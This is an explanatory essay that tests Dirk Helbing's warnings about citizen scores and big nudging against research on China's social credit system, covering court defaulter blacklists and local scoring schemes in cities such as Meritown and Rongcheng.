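# Dirk Helbing's warnings about citizen scores and China's social credit system

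## What Helbing says about citizen scores and why he fears them

Dirk Helbing is a physicist and professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich. In 2020 he told the Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute for advanced study in Berlin, that he came to the study of society by modelling crowds of pedestrians as if they were gases or fluids. Since 2015 he has warned that governments and companies could use personal data to rate people and rule them.

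Helbing uses "Citizen Score" to mean a single number that rates a person's whole conduct and decides their access to loans, jobs and travel. In an interview with the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, he added that the points would also determine which rights a citizen has. He uses "big nudging" to mean steering people's choices with personal data collected on a large scale. An ordinary nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as placing an apple in front of a muffin. Big nudging fits that change to what a company or government knows about each person. Helbing sees the score as the next step for governments that find nudging too unreliable. Unlike a nudge, a score penalizes people for choosing the muffin.

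He fears that both lead to a totalitarian technocracy, meaning rule by experts and algorithms that extends to everything a person does. He also calls it "technological totalitarianism" and "digital fascism". In *Digital Democracies will be able to combine the best of all systems*, an interview with Velev (2020), he described it as a mixture of communism (a command economy), feudalism (a hierarchy of people) and fascism (suppression).

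China is his main example. Scholars have since found that the national score he describes does not exist. This undermines his description of China but does not settle whether his reasoning is sound.

### The claim in his texts, 2015 to 2026

In November 2015 Helbing and Evangelos Pournaras, then a colleague at ETH, published a short commentary in *Nature*, "Build digital democracy". They wrote that the Chinese government had begun to rate its citizens' behaviour, and that loans, jobs and travel visas would depend on a person's score, web history and political opinion. They cited one news story in *Computerworld* for this. The passage is two sentences long, and much of the commentary is about Nervousnet, an open network of phone sensors that the two were building as an alternative to corporate data collection.

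Helbing gives a fuller account in a manifesto he wrote with eight others, including the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. It came out in German in *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* in 2015, and in English in 2017 as Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* A box headed "Spotlight on China" contains the description that later readers remembered. According to the box, every citizen is ranked on a one-dimensional scale, and everything they do adds or subtracts points, including their clicks on the Internet and whether their conduct is politically correct. The total affects their credit terms and their access to certain jobs and travel visas. The behaviour of friends and acquaintances also affects the score, which Helbing and his co-authors call clan liability, so everyone has a reason to watch everyone else and unorthodox thinkers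 end up isolated.

The nine authors hedge this claim only in the main text, where they write that "according to recent reports" every Chinese citizen will receive a score. In the box they describe the score as "now being implemented" and the rating of all citizens as a present fact, without mentioning that the claim rests on press reports. The box has no individual byline, whereas the one on big nudging names Helbing, so the whole group is responsible for it.

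Helbing did not at first expect the West to adopt citizen scores. In *The battle for informational self-determination* (2015), ETH Zurich's press release for the *Nature* commentary, he was firmly convinced that a citizen score would not suit the culture of Western democracies, and he saw signs that "we are now on the right track". In the gloomier English manifesto, Helbing and his co-authors wrote that credit checks and personalised prices put the West on "a similar path". Later, in *Digital Fascism Rising?* (The Globalist, October 2017), he wrote of a new fascism with "global dimensions" and treated Karma Police, a British surveillance programme, as a Citizen Score that China was also testing.

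The political situation had changed by 2017. Helbing pointed to the gains of a right-wing party in the German election, which he attributed partly to voter targeting and social bots, and to authoritarian tendencies in Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Spain. New evidence about scoring does not explain his turn to pessimism, because journalists had already exposed Karma Police in September 2015, weeks before he gave ETH his hopeful quotation. His pessimism later wavered, and in a 2020 essay for the Wissenschaftskolleg he praised Western Europe for protecting privacy during the pandemic and wondered whether this was "the dawn of a new society".

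In the same essay, Helbing recalled his gravest warning, which was against a system that could decide on its own who lives and who dies, using a citizen score that reflected each person's "systemic value". Helbing (2020) went further in a July 2020 blog post, writing that some people had already worked on such systems. He describes two ways a score might lead to deaths. In the first, which involves rationing, a country produces a hundred thousand cars and hands them out in order of score until none are left. If the same rule applied to goods and services in general, and production were cut by a third to meet environmental targets, there might be a score "below which one could not survive". The second, from a draft chapter he posted in August 2020, starts with an automated car that cannot brake in time. A law allows the car's algorithm to select a victim by some measure of worth to society,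 and later, in a shortage, the same algorithm is used to determine who goes without.

Every step in both chains of reasoning is a supposition. Doctors did ration care in the spring of 2020, but by Helbing's own account the old and the seriously ill fared worst, not people who had read the wrong news. The draft chapter is also an unreliable source, because it leans heavily on press reports and speculates that nanoparticles in food or air might one day read and steer thoughts. It lists more offences that lose people points in China than the manifesto does, adding late rent, too few visits to a grandmother and crossing on a red light, and it includes slower Internet among the penalties. A year later, Helbing and eight co-authors asked in *Triage 4.0* whether data-driven medicine was still compatible with the constitution (Helbing, Beschorner and colleagues, 2021).

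In February 2022 Helbing showed a lecture slide about algorithms that control supply chains, feed pigs and, to some extent in China, control people. Chinese students took it to equate them with pigs, the slide spread online, and he and his family received death threats. Helbing, Seele and Beschorner replied that May in *Humans Degraded to Data Points* (2022). They still maintained that the Social Credit Score "decides who has what rights", but qualified the claim with "in principle".

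Helbing's more recent work has a different emphasis. *Democracy by Design* (Helbing, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) discusses big nudging as a threat to the right to form one's own opinion. *Repairing, Reviving, and Upgrading Democracies in the Age of AI* (Helbing and Mahajan, 2025) examines how algorithmic control and surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour, have affected democratic principles. *Emerging Cybernetic Societies in the Age of Nano-, Neuro-and Quantum Technologies* (Helbing, 2025) turns to devices that connect bodies and brains to networks. The newest paper, *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), is the introduction to a handbook, and Helbing is a co-author. It lists ten difficulties with using AI to govern societies. Although it does not mention a citizen score, it includes all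 the reasoning that Helbing and Pournaras used against central control in 2015.

### Seven consequences for a democracy

The manifesto's authors use China as an illustration and then argue about somewhere else. They ask what would follow "were similar principles to spread in democratic countries", and they add that it would make no difference whether a state or an influential company set the rules. They expect seven results:

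1. Tracking every activity that leaves a digital trace produces a "naked" citizen, who loses privacy and, by degrees, dignity.
2. Choices stop being free, because a choice that the rule-maker considers wrong has a cost.
3. Every small mistake brings a punishment and everyone is a suspect, so the presumption of innocence lapses. Predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime, could even lead to punishment for offences that nobody has committed.
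4. Algorithms make errors, and the people who suffer from them can barely defend themselves. Arbitrariness replaces fair treatment.
5. People whose goals come from outside cannot develop in their own way, and pluralism goes with them.
6. Local culture and social norms no longer guide people on how to behave in a particular situation.
7. Control of a society by a single measure leads to more conflict and less security, with instability of the kind seen in financial markets.

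Most of these are wrongs to individuals, which a constitutional lawyer could assess one at a time. The last is an empirical forecast, and to support it Helbing needs his other argument, which comes from complexity science, the study of systems that are hard to predict or control because their many parts interact.

### The argument from complexity

This argument would count against a citizen score even if honest and kind people ran it. It starts from a goal function, a rule that turns the state of a society into one number for the ruler to raise. Helbing and Pournaras ask whether that number should measure gross domestic product per head or sustainability, power or peace, average lifespan or happiness. They see no way to decide, and in the manifesto Helbing and his co-authors add that people often find out only afterwards which goal would have been better.

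A score for individuals raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Helbing gives no formula, but the simplest points scheme of the sort he describes is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x records one kind of conduct, such as paying bills on time or visiting a parent, and each w is the number of points that conduct adds or subtracts. Whoever sets the weights decides how many visits make up for a late payment. Data cannot settle that, because it is a judgement about what matters. Two people with quite different lives can also have the same S, and an official who sees only S cannot tell them apart. Pournaras and colleagues call relying on a one-dimensional goal "a gross over-simplification".

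Helbing also argues that as society becomes more networked, its complexity grows faster than the volume of data about it, the data grow faster than the capacity to process them, and processing capacity grows faster than the capacity to transmit data. He concludes that a control centre misses more and more of what people on the spot know. His favourite example is traffic lights, which can reduce congestion better by responding to the cars in front of them than under a centralised system. The example is convenient because everyone agrees on what traffic lights are for and engineers can count the cars. For society as a whole, his ranking of growth rates is a conjecture, because there is no agreed measure of complexity to compare with the volume of data.

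At least one case suggests that central control by data can succeed when the task is limited. In the early 1970s the Chilean government had factories report their output to a control centre, which told them how to adapt. According to an essay on Deutsche Telekom's website, the system worked surprisingly well for its time and helped the government cope with a general strike. However, coordinating factories is a far smaller job than coordinating everything people do.

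Helbing also fears that citizen scores would reduce diversity. A group can find better answers than its individual members if they gather information and make up their minds independently. When the same algorithm prompts all of them, they tend to make the same mistakes, which no longer cancel out when their views are pooled. A citizen score would give people a financial reason to conform and, if it counted their friends' conduct, to avoid dissenters. Helbing and his co-authors compare the result to a loss of biodiversity, because a society with fewer ways of living has fewer ways to respond when something unexpected happens.

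The principle is plausible, but the manifesto offers little evidence for it. The authors write that totalitarian regimes often end in conflict with their neighbours, but they don't name one or consider the regimes that lasted. They also cite the German swine flu campaign of 2009, which encouraged everybody to get vaccinated. Some of those vaccinated were later found to have developed narcolepsy. This shows that a general recommendation can do unforeseen harm, but not that people deciding for themselves would have done better, since they knew no more about narcolepsy than the health authorities did.

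The two arguments are also in tension, because a score can abolish autonomy only if control works, and control fails if society is too complex to steer. Both can still be true, since a government may get people to behave as it wishes without getting the prosperity or peace it hoped their behaviour would bring. But then complexity is an argument only against rulers who care about results. A government that wants obedience for its own sake can ignore it, and knowing that the policy is inefficient does not help the people with low scores.

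### Which steps need a single score

The argument is conditional, so a mistake about China does not refute it. But the mistake removes the proof that a state can build such a system and make a large population live under it. It also makes it important to know which of the seven consequences depend on a single all-purpose score, because an authority can also punish people using separate files and lists.

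Tracking alone is enough to take away privacy, so citizens would still be "naked" if a state stored every click but never calculated a score. An authority abandons the presumption of innocence whenever it punishes people on suspicion, and it needs only a list of names to do that. People are treated unfairly when an error leads to a penalty and they have no effective appeal. This can happen without a single score, though a score would make it more serious because one wrong entry would affect a person at every bank, job interview and ticket office.

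Helbing's charge that citizen scores undermine free choice is harder to assess. Every parking fine penalizes a choice, and hardly anyone thinks parking fines end autonomy. His charge is stronger when the penalty is for a lawful act, such as reading a critical newspaper, and affects an unrelated part of life, such as whether the reader can board a train. An all-purpose score extends penalties to unrelated areas automatically, but authorities could do much of this without a score by agreeing to enforce one another's penalties.

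The objections about pluralism and local norms depend more on the single scale. Where there are many rankings, a person who does badly in one may do well in another. A bad debtor, for example, can be a respected nurse and a good neighbour. A universal score removes that possibility, and if a central office sets the weights, it also overrides what the neighbours think. The complaint about local norms would apply less to a town that chose its own criteria, though the one about privacy would apply no less. The forecast of instability depends most on the single scale, because the authors derive it from control by "a one-dimensional goal function". Perhaps a hundred separate penalties serving one political aim would have the same effect, but the trouble would then lie in the aim and the lack of any means to contest it, rather than in the score.

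The range of decisions based on a score also matters. A lender's credit score is a single number, but it has a narrow purpose, and the lender can check it against what borrowers later do. The complaint that no one goal is right for a whole society doesn't apply to this use, but it begins to apply when employers or border officials use the same score for things it was never meant to measure.

Helbing's remedies address the concentration of data more than rating itself. He wants each person to have a personal data store and to decide who may use its contents. He also wants information filters that users can adjust, an effective complaints procedure and online platforms where citizens can deliberate. He would keep some ratings. In the manifesto, he and his co-authors recommend "sophisticated reputation systems considering multiple criteria", and he and Pournaras planned to build reputation systems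 into Nervousnet.

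## China's national system: blacklists instead of a single score

### From a blog post to *Nature*

In *Nature*, Helbing and Pournaras cited a news story about a blog post by Jay Stanley, a privacy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Stanley's post, *China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans* (5 October 2015), described a score between 350 and 950, tied to each person's identity card and run by Alibaba and Tencent. Posting political opinions without permission lowered the score, and so did having friends who posted them. A high score made it easier to get travel permits. The scheme was supposedly voluntary, but Stanley wrote that the government would make it compulsory by 2020.

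Stanley relied mainly on one article and made his summary conditional on its accuracy. His source may have been *In China, Your Credit Score Is Now Affected By Your Political Opinions* (2015), which the blog hbwatch reposted that month. It has the same score range, the same two companies and the same penalty for friends' opinions.

Computerworld's *Orwellian Citizen Score* (2015) followed on 7 October. It opened by stating that every citizen in China "is being assigned a credit score", and it said people there could already track theirs in an app called Sesame Credit. The next day, Stanley updated his post to say that others had questioned his source. He wished he had warned readers about it more clearly, given the language barrier and how few journalists with direct knowledge of China had covered the subject.

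Helbing and Pournaras cited the Computerworld story a month later and did not mention Stanley's doubts. They also left out Alibaba and Tencent, presenting the Chinese government as the only one doing the rating. The phrase "citizen score" probably came from these sources too, since both Stanley and Computerworld had used it. The 2017 manifesto in Scientific American still listed the Computerworld story as further reading, more than a year after the update.

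### How people mistook Sesame Credit for the state's score

Sesame Credit is a private score, from 350 to 950, run by an affiliate of Alibaba, the online shopping company. The Los Angeles Times' *China prepares to rank its citizens on 'social credit'* (2015) reported that customers with more than 750 points could rent a car or book a hotel room without a deposit. One promotion let top scorers use an express security lane at Beijing's main airport, which the newspaper took as a sign that the company was cooperating with the government.

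In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a planning outline for a social credit system, to run until 2020. In January 2015 the central bank allowed eight firms, including Sesame Credit and a Tencent company, to prepare personal credit reports, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Anyone who knew about the plan and then saw the Sesame Credit app could easily conclude that the app was the plan's first stage. Fortune (2016), for example, described the eight companies as taking part in the first experiments with China's "social credit scoring system". The central bank eventually gave none of the eight a licence of its own.

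The 2020 deadline probably also came from the outline, but the outline sets no deadline for a compulsory score. Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer at Yale who studies and translates Chinese law, points out in *Untrustworthy* that the outline doesn't mention a score at all.

Some details of Helbing's description trace back to a customer loyalty scheme. Stanley had written that 700 points brought easy access to a Singapore travel permit. That was a perk for good customers, but in *Nature* it became a general rule that travel visas would depend on a score. Credit China, a government website, holds official records, though Computerworld reported that anyone could look up a citizen's score there. Alibaba said that nobody could see a person's Sesame score without their permission.

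Sesame Credit was not entirely separate from the state, however. *The Complicated Truth About China's Social Credit System* (2022) cites the China researcher Mareike Ohlberg, who says that some cities running pilot schemes had agreed to exchange data with firms such as Alibaba and Tencent and use it to assess residents. The article adds that the data had little protection and that outsiders could not see how algorithms turned it into a score, although Sesame Credit did disclose some of the types of data it used. There were therefore grounds for worry about Sesame Credit, but they concerned particular cities rather than a national score.

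### The three parts of the system

Daum divides the social credit system into three parts. The first is financial credit reporting, which estimates whether people will repay loans and resembles what lenders do in many other countries. The second is blacklists and joint punishment for those who break laws and regulations. The third is moral education, which includes campaigns for honesty and the city scores. A fraud conviction would matter to all three, but each has its own purpose and methods.

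According to Daum, the system mainly uses records that authorities already create, such as penalties, permits and licences, so it does not require the government to watch what people click on. It gathers these records under one identification number for each person or organisation and publishes some of them for a limited time. He acknowledges that this could make tracking easier, but he does not think it greatly expands what the state collects.

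Officials do rate companies, usually within one field. Liu (2026), a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, wrote that the tax authority had graded 54.67 million businesses that year on how they paid their taxes and fees. In food safety, a producer with a good record may get faster service from inspectors, and one with a bad record may be inspected more often.

More serious breaches can put a company or person on a blacklist. Under joint punishment, other authorities that have signed an agreement with the one that made the listing consider it when they award licences, public contracts or subsidies. In Daum's example, a business blacklisted for selling tainted food may have trouble getting permission to trade securities.

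Joint punishment therefore extends a penalty into an unrelated part of life, which is one of the things Helbing feared from a Citizen Score. But it starts from a breach of a legal duty, and the person affected can at least find out which authority made the listing. That may not help much because, as Daum notes, China lacks independent courts that might restrain the police.

### The court defaulter list

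Most stories about Chinese citizens barred from flying are about one blacklist, the Supreme People's Court's list of people who disobey judgments. Daum writes that travel bans are "essentially unique" to this list.

A typical case begins when someone loses a lawsuit over a debt and does not pay. The winner asks a court to enforce the judgment, and the court looks for assets. The court should decide whether to blacklist the debtor based on what it finds. The Supreme People's Court's definition, carried by GMT8 Press, separates debtors who can pay but don't, or who resist enforcement, from those who have completely lost the ability to pay. According to the Supreme People's Court's work report (2026), courts do not blacklist debtors who have no assets, and they can give a grace period to those who are willing and might be able to pay.

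Since 2013 the court has published defaulters' names online, together with partly obscured identity numbers (Cao, 2026, *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*). The court's newspaper, the People's Court Daily (2026), describes nine kinds of spending that debtors must give up unless their life or work requires it. These include flights, holidays, soft sleeper berths on trains and every seat on the fastest trains (those with numbers beginning with G). Debtors can still buy ordinary seats on slower trains.

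Fortune (2019) summarised a newspaper profile of one man on the list, David Kong, whose publishing venture collapsed in 2015, leaving him unable to repay about $240,000. He could no longer fly or borrow money, and his status put off employers. His listing affected the three things Helbing names, loans, jobs and travel, even though nobody had calculated a score for him.

The ban on spending is legally separate from the list and reaches more people. According to Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, courts impose it on individuals whose assets are insufficient to meet a judgment. The People's Court Daily described the case of a man surnamed Yan, who had guaranteed a company's debt of more than 900,000 yuan. The court found nothing to seize and suspended enforcement, but the ban stayed in force. Yan kept flying and taking high-speed G trains, and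 he received more than 290,000 yuan through his own and other people's WeChat accounts without declaring it. He still refused to pay after being detained, and a court sentenced him to eighteen months in prison.

Yan was hiding money, but an honest debtor with no assets may face the same flight ban. People who can't pay, unlike those who won't, are protected from the public list, but they don't necessarily regain the right to fly.

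A defaulter gets off the list by complying with the judgment or reaching a settlement. This is little help to someone who will never have the money, and China has no nationwide procedure for personal bankruptcy. Shenzhen has had its own procedure since 2021, but Chambers reports that its court had settled only 350 cases by the end of 2024.

### How many people are on the list

The Supreme People's Court has published changes in the list more readily than totals. Its figures for 2024, reposted by the brokerage site Webull, show 2.457 million new entries and 2.821 million removals through credit repair. China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) reported that the list shrank in 2024 for the first time in a decade. It shrank by another 5.2% in 2025, according to the work report. For January to September 2026, the court gave only the change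 in new listings, a fall of 1.04%.

Older press reports give larger numbers. According to SHINE's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5m defaulters*, courts had put more than 14.5 million people on the list by July 2019 and had blocked about 27.3 million plane ticket purchases. The 14.5 million probably includes everyone ever listed, because only about 8.5 million were on the list in late 2023, before its first recorded decline. Subtracting the net removals of 2024 and then 5.2% gives a rough estimate of somewhat under eight million people at the end of 2025. That is well below one per cent of the population, whereas Helbing wrote that all citizens were rated.

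Shao Changmao, an official in the court's enforcement department, called the decline in the number of listed debtors a "positive signal". But the courts have also become more selective about whom they list, so a shorter list does not prove that debtors have become more honest. In the first nine months of 2026, new listings fell while enforcement cases rose by 10.12%.

The system also fails to stop some of the people it targets. Courts convicted 4,461 people in 2025 of refusing to obey judgments. Cao describes a debtor surnamed Gu who made 25 trips abroad despite his restrictions and got around a frozen bank account by linking his parents-in-law's cards to WeChat. His case is hard to reconcile with a state that records and scores everything people do.

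### Do relatives and friends pay as well?

The national rules ban sending a debtor's children to costly private schools, which is the closest they come to the manifesto's "clan liability". Chambers lists this ban among the spending restrictions, along with bans on buying property and luxury cars.

The rule targets parents who claim they have no money to repay a creditor but still pay school fees. It does not keep the child out of state schools or give the child a rating. It can still harm a child, who owes nothing, because the child may have to leave their school and friends over something a parent did.

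According to an article on Today in the Markets, defaulters' families are barred from government jobs. If that is right, the restriction comes closer to clan liability than the school rule does, because a relative's job takes nothing from the creditor. But the claim comes from a press report, not the text of a law, so we should be cautious about relying on it.

Courts also punish outsiders who help debtors hide assets. In one case reported in the People's Court Daily, a property company's legal officer received 21 months in prison for his own part in sham sales and lawsuits. Unlike the score Helbing described, neither the school rule nor these prosecutions gives people a reason to avoid dissenters.

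### The rules since 2019

In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that helps run the system, said that authorities may not use personal scores to punish people. The government published a draft social credit law for comment in November 2022, but it had not passed by March 2025. That month, the Communist Party and the State Council issued 23 measures for improving the system, which did not introduce a national score for individuals either. An April 2026 plan concerns the rating of companies.

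In the same month, new rules took effect on how people and companies can repair their credit standing after a breach. *No Easy Way Through Credit Repair*, a commentary in Economic Daily (2026), explains that repair only changes a record's status from unrepaired to repaired and never deletes the facts. The history therefore stays on file even if the restrictions end.

Individual agencies have meanwhile kept writing rules for their own blacklists. LexisNexis China's *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026) describes the market regulator's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover listing after a relatively severe administrative penalty. Zhang and Li (2026), also of Xinhua, reported that the financial regulator had issued trial rules for its list five days earlier, with an instruction to be cautious about whom to include.

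People's Daily Online (2026) reported that in November 2026 the planning agency and the central bank issued the newest rule, a national list of incentives for trustworthy conduct that sets out who may grant them and to whom. Seven years after its statement on scores, the government is still expanding the system by adding lists and procedures, and there is no sign that it is merging them into one number.

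### Helbing's assertions compared with the findings

| Helbing's assertion | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| China rates all citizens on one scale | No national score exists. Some cities have their own. |
| Everything people do adds or subtracts points, including clicks | The national system mainly uses official records, such as penalties and judgments. |
| Political conduct affects the score | There is no national score to affect. China does punish speech, through its laws. |
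| Friends' behaviour counts | No national rule of this kind is known. Debtors' children can lose places at costly private schools. |
| The score decides credit terms | Lenders use financial credit reports. Court defaulters have trouble borrowing. |
| The score decides access to jobs | Blacklists can affect professional licences and put off employers. |
| The score decides travel visas | This probably began as a Sesame Credit perk. Court defaulters cannot take flights or the fastest trains. |

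Helbing was most accurate about the consequences and least accurate about their causes. Some people in China lose access to loans, jobs and travel, but usually because they disobeyed a court, not because an algorithm scored their reading habits and friends.

### A myth with real effects

Daum wrote his essay in reply to the philosopher Wessel Reijers, who had defined social credit systems by surveillance, scoring, and rewards and punishments. Daum doubts that China's system would meet that definition. Vincent Brussee, a Dutch researcher who has written a book about the system, also calls the national score a myth. Both criticise a common picture of China, and Helbing's account is one version of it.

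Neither Daum nor Brussee thinks the Chinese state is harmless. Daum writes that reports from Xinjiang, where the authorities have used facial recognition to profile a minority, already confirm fears about invasive data collection. Brussee agrees that Chinese surveillance is real and that its harshest forms lie outside the social credit system. Daum considers the myth harmful partly because it draws attention away from those forms. He suggests that if social credit mostly enforces existing laws, critics should worry about the unjust ones, such as those that limit speech.

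In a 2019 paper for the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI), Séverine Arsène called the system "a chimera with real claws", meaning that the all-seeing score is a myth but the blacklists are real. She differs from Daum mostly in emphasis, since Daum describes the same blacklists and says that Chinese lawyers still argue about whether the travel bans are legal and how long they should last. But her phrase makes it clearer that people can still have much to fear from social credit, as David Kong's experience suggests. Readers of Daum could easily conclude otherwise because the score is a myth.

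Daum and Stanley disagree more sharply about whether China is useful as a warning. Stanley hoped that the Chinese system would become "household knowledge" in the United States, as an example of what to avoid. Daum thinks that an exaggerated example makes anything less invasive seem acceptable, so people lower their guard against what companies and governments do at home.

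## A Chinese city that did score its residents

China has no national score, but a few of its cities have built something close to the one Helbing describes. The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied one of them in *Trusting by Numbers*, a 2024 article in *Critical Sociology*. The city has a million inhabitants, and they call it Meritown to keep it anonymous. Its scheme is considered a national model. It tracks a wider range of behaviour than any other in China, according to *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary of the article by the Stanford research centre SCCEI.

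Liu and Rona-Tas worked mainly from the city's 2019 regulation, which lists the rules and the points for each. They also read 45 other local documents that mention credit. During fieldwork from 2019 to 2022 they observed life in three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. They used two databases of Chinese law to check which of the listed offences the law already punished.

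Most Chinese cities have no such scheme. SCCEI counts 19 among about 330 cities. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) found 56 personal scoring systems in early 2024, but it included smaller, county-level cities and schemes that mention no penalties.

### How the points work

Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points, linked to their national identity number. An office that answers to the local Party secretary and the mayor then applies 389 rules, of which 124 reward people and 265 punish them. The resulting score puts each person in one of eight levels, from AAA down to D. Someone with 1,000 points is rated A.

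Traffic police, banks and other agencies supply records. Village and residential committee staff report everyday conduct, such as how people dispose of rubbish. Residents rated AAA get perks such as a discount on heating bills, while those rated D face police monitoring. Residents can appeal against their scores online.

For 71 severe offences, the city lowers a person's level immediately instead of just taking off points. A conviction for drunk driving, for example, moves someone from AAA to B. A quarter of these offences are political, more than any other kind, and two-thirds of those involve petitioning. Petitioning means taking a complaint to the authorities, often as a last resort. It is legal in China, but local officials often discourage it.

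SCCEI gives these examples of points:

| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Taking part in disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| Volunteering for 300 hours | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching at a public school | −20 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |

Suppose a man with 1,000 points loses 50 for abusing a relative and then earns 50 by volunteering. His score is again 1,000, the same as that of a neighbour who did neither. A court would consider what he intended and what happened, but nobody could learn either from his total.

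The number of hours he needs is uncertain because SCCEI gives two inconsistent rates. In its example, 300 hours earn 50 points, but it also reports that ordinary citizens get 2 points for every 10 hours, which means he would need only 250. Either way, he could make up for the abuse with six to eight weeks of full-time volunteering.

Taking part in disease control would have earned a resident twice as many points as that penalty took away. The city added its pandemic rules quickly, and it created more rewards for volunteering when it wanted to promote civic engagement. The points therefore depend partly on what officials need at the time, which makes them a poor measure of how trustworthy a person is.

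### How far Helbing's description fits

Like the Citizen Score Helbing warned about, Meritown's scheme uses a single scale for debts, driving, politics and family life, and officials can use it against people who complain. Other places have penalised petitioners too. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, which summarises a 2022 study by Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao, reports that at least ten local governments had written penalties for petitioners and protesters into their schemes.

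Many of the rules are also vague. Liu and Rona-Tas classify a fifth of the severe offences as "unspecified", and they argue that vague wording lets officials apply the scheme as they see fit. Helbing expected errors in algorithms to cause arbitrary treatment, but in Meritown the discretion of officials seems to be the greater danger.

The scheme treats rural residents worse than urban ones. Rural residents face 28% of the penalties and get 6% of the opportunities for rewards, while urban residents face 12% of the penalties and get 48% of the opportunities. These are presumably shares of the rules aimed at particular groups, since most rules apply to everyone.

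Government employees have more ways to earn points, but the city also watches them more closely. They can lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to clients. They must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 only volunteering has counted. Helbing warns mostly about a state controlling its citizens, but Meritown also uses its score to discipline its own staff.

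Other findings weaken his case. The law already punished 66% of the conduct that lost residents points and 83% of the severe offences, so much of the scheme added a second penalty to an existing one. But about a third of the penalties, or roughly ninety rules, covered conduct that the law did not punish. About twelve of those rules concerned severe offences. About twelve of the severe offences involved petitioning, and these may be largely the same rules, though the percentages alone cannot prove it.

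The data also come from officials and committee staff, not from people's online clicks. This limits how much the city learns, though it doesn't guarantee privacy, because someone from the residential committee may notice things that a web browser cannot. In his dissertation on Meritown, *Governing Everything*, Liu found that agencies produced data only on certain groups and for selective purposes, and that officials' need for evidence of good government shaped the results. He compares the data to a zoo rather than the wild. In *Metricocracy*, a talk at Harvard, Liu (2025) said that a system designed for control had instead produced "opacity, distortion, and disillusionment". This supports Helbing's argument that central controllers miss much of what happens locally, but it also makes total control through a score less likely.

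The right to appeal is further evidence against Helbing and his co-authors, who expected people to have almost no defence against errors. An appeal can correct a false record, but it is less useful to someone who did petition the government and thinks nobody should lose points for it.

### Friends and relatives

SCCEI quotes only a few of Meritown's 389 rules, and none of those penalises people for what their friends do. According to a 2020 research note carried by Fondsnieuws, social credit does not rate people by the actions of friends or family members.

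That is slightly too broad for families. In a village in Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, two parents received ten points each because their son was serving in the army in Tibet, according to the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system*. Szwajnoch's *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance* (2025) also examines a local score for whole households. But neither case involves friends, and the parents gained points rather than losing them.

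A low score might isolate people even without a rule about friends. In a nationwide online survey that Xu, Kostka and Cao analysed, 62% of respondents said they would see a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them. People don't always act as they predict in surveys, but this result suggests Helbing was right to worry about the social effects of a bad rating.

### Suining and Rongcheng

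Suining, a county of 1.3 million people in Jiangsu province, published its residents' ratings as early as March 2010. Global Voices' *China county citizens subject to moral appraisal* (2010) reported that people could get a bad score for defaulting on a loan, running a red light or having a second child. According to SHINE's *New evaluation system gets low marks*, the county published names, addresses and the reasons residents gained or lost points, such as a late gas bill.

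Residents rated A or B got favourable treatment when they applied for loans, business licences and education. The county encouraged banks and authorities to look more strictly at those rated C or D, of whom there were only 24. The scheme caused an outcry about privacy, which the official in charge dismissed. He said the government was careful about what it published and had left out records of prostitution.

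Brussee writes in *China's social credit score* that Suining reportedly also deducted points for petitions and online comments. If it did, Suining is the closest known match to Helbing's claim that political opinions affect the score, and it predates that claim by five years.

Official media later criticised many of the early city schemes. The most common complaints were that scores illegally restricted people's rights or recorded behaviour unrelated to credit. Some of the resistance to citizen scores therefore came from within the Chinese state, on much the same grounds as Helbing's objections.

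Rongcheng kept its scheme for longer. When the South China Morning Post reported from there in early 2019, a villager named Yang Qiuyun was recording her neighbours' good deeds with pen and paper. At the end of each month she added up the points on an old calculator. One man got 2 points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop, and another got 30 for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan. At that rate, someone who couldn't afford a television would have to work for 120 hours to earn as many points. Nobody in her part of the village had lost any points in the scheme's first year.

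The city treated petitioners much more harshly. Under rules from July 2018, anyone who petitioned in "sensitive areas" of Beijing dropped straight to a D. People with that rating could not get government subsidies or apply for government jobs, and they faced restrictions on loans. A man surnamed Gao sent more than 1,000 online letters asking the government for help with his mother's medical dispute, which had lasted two decades. In three weeks, the city deducted 10 points for each of 95 repeated complaints, a total of 950 points, and he fell to a D.

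In 2021, two years after the central government objected to penalties based on scores, Rongcheng changed its rules. According to Brussee, residents now had to apply to take part, and the city could only reward them. Szwajnoch explains that the government had not banned scoring itself, so local schemes turned towards rewards.

### What residents think of the scores

Even before the change, few people on the streets of urban Rongcheng had heard of their score. A taxi driver told the South China Morning Post that it was propaganda and had nothing to do with his life. Public employees took the score more seriously. A senior employee at the city's hospital said she drove more carefully because she would lose points as well as money for a traffic offence. Applicants for permanent jobs at public institutions needed at least an A.

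Li and Kostka interviewed 44 Chinese citizens about local government schemes for their paper *Accepting but not engaging with it*. Most accepted the schemes but did not actively take part. Some didn't know about them, and others thought a decent score took too much effort or found the benefits unappealing. Interviewees also worried about privacy and about the algorithms' accuracy and fairness. A sample of 44 cannot show how common each view is, but since a score has little influence on people who ignore it, the interviews suggest a limit to Helbing's fears.

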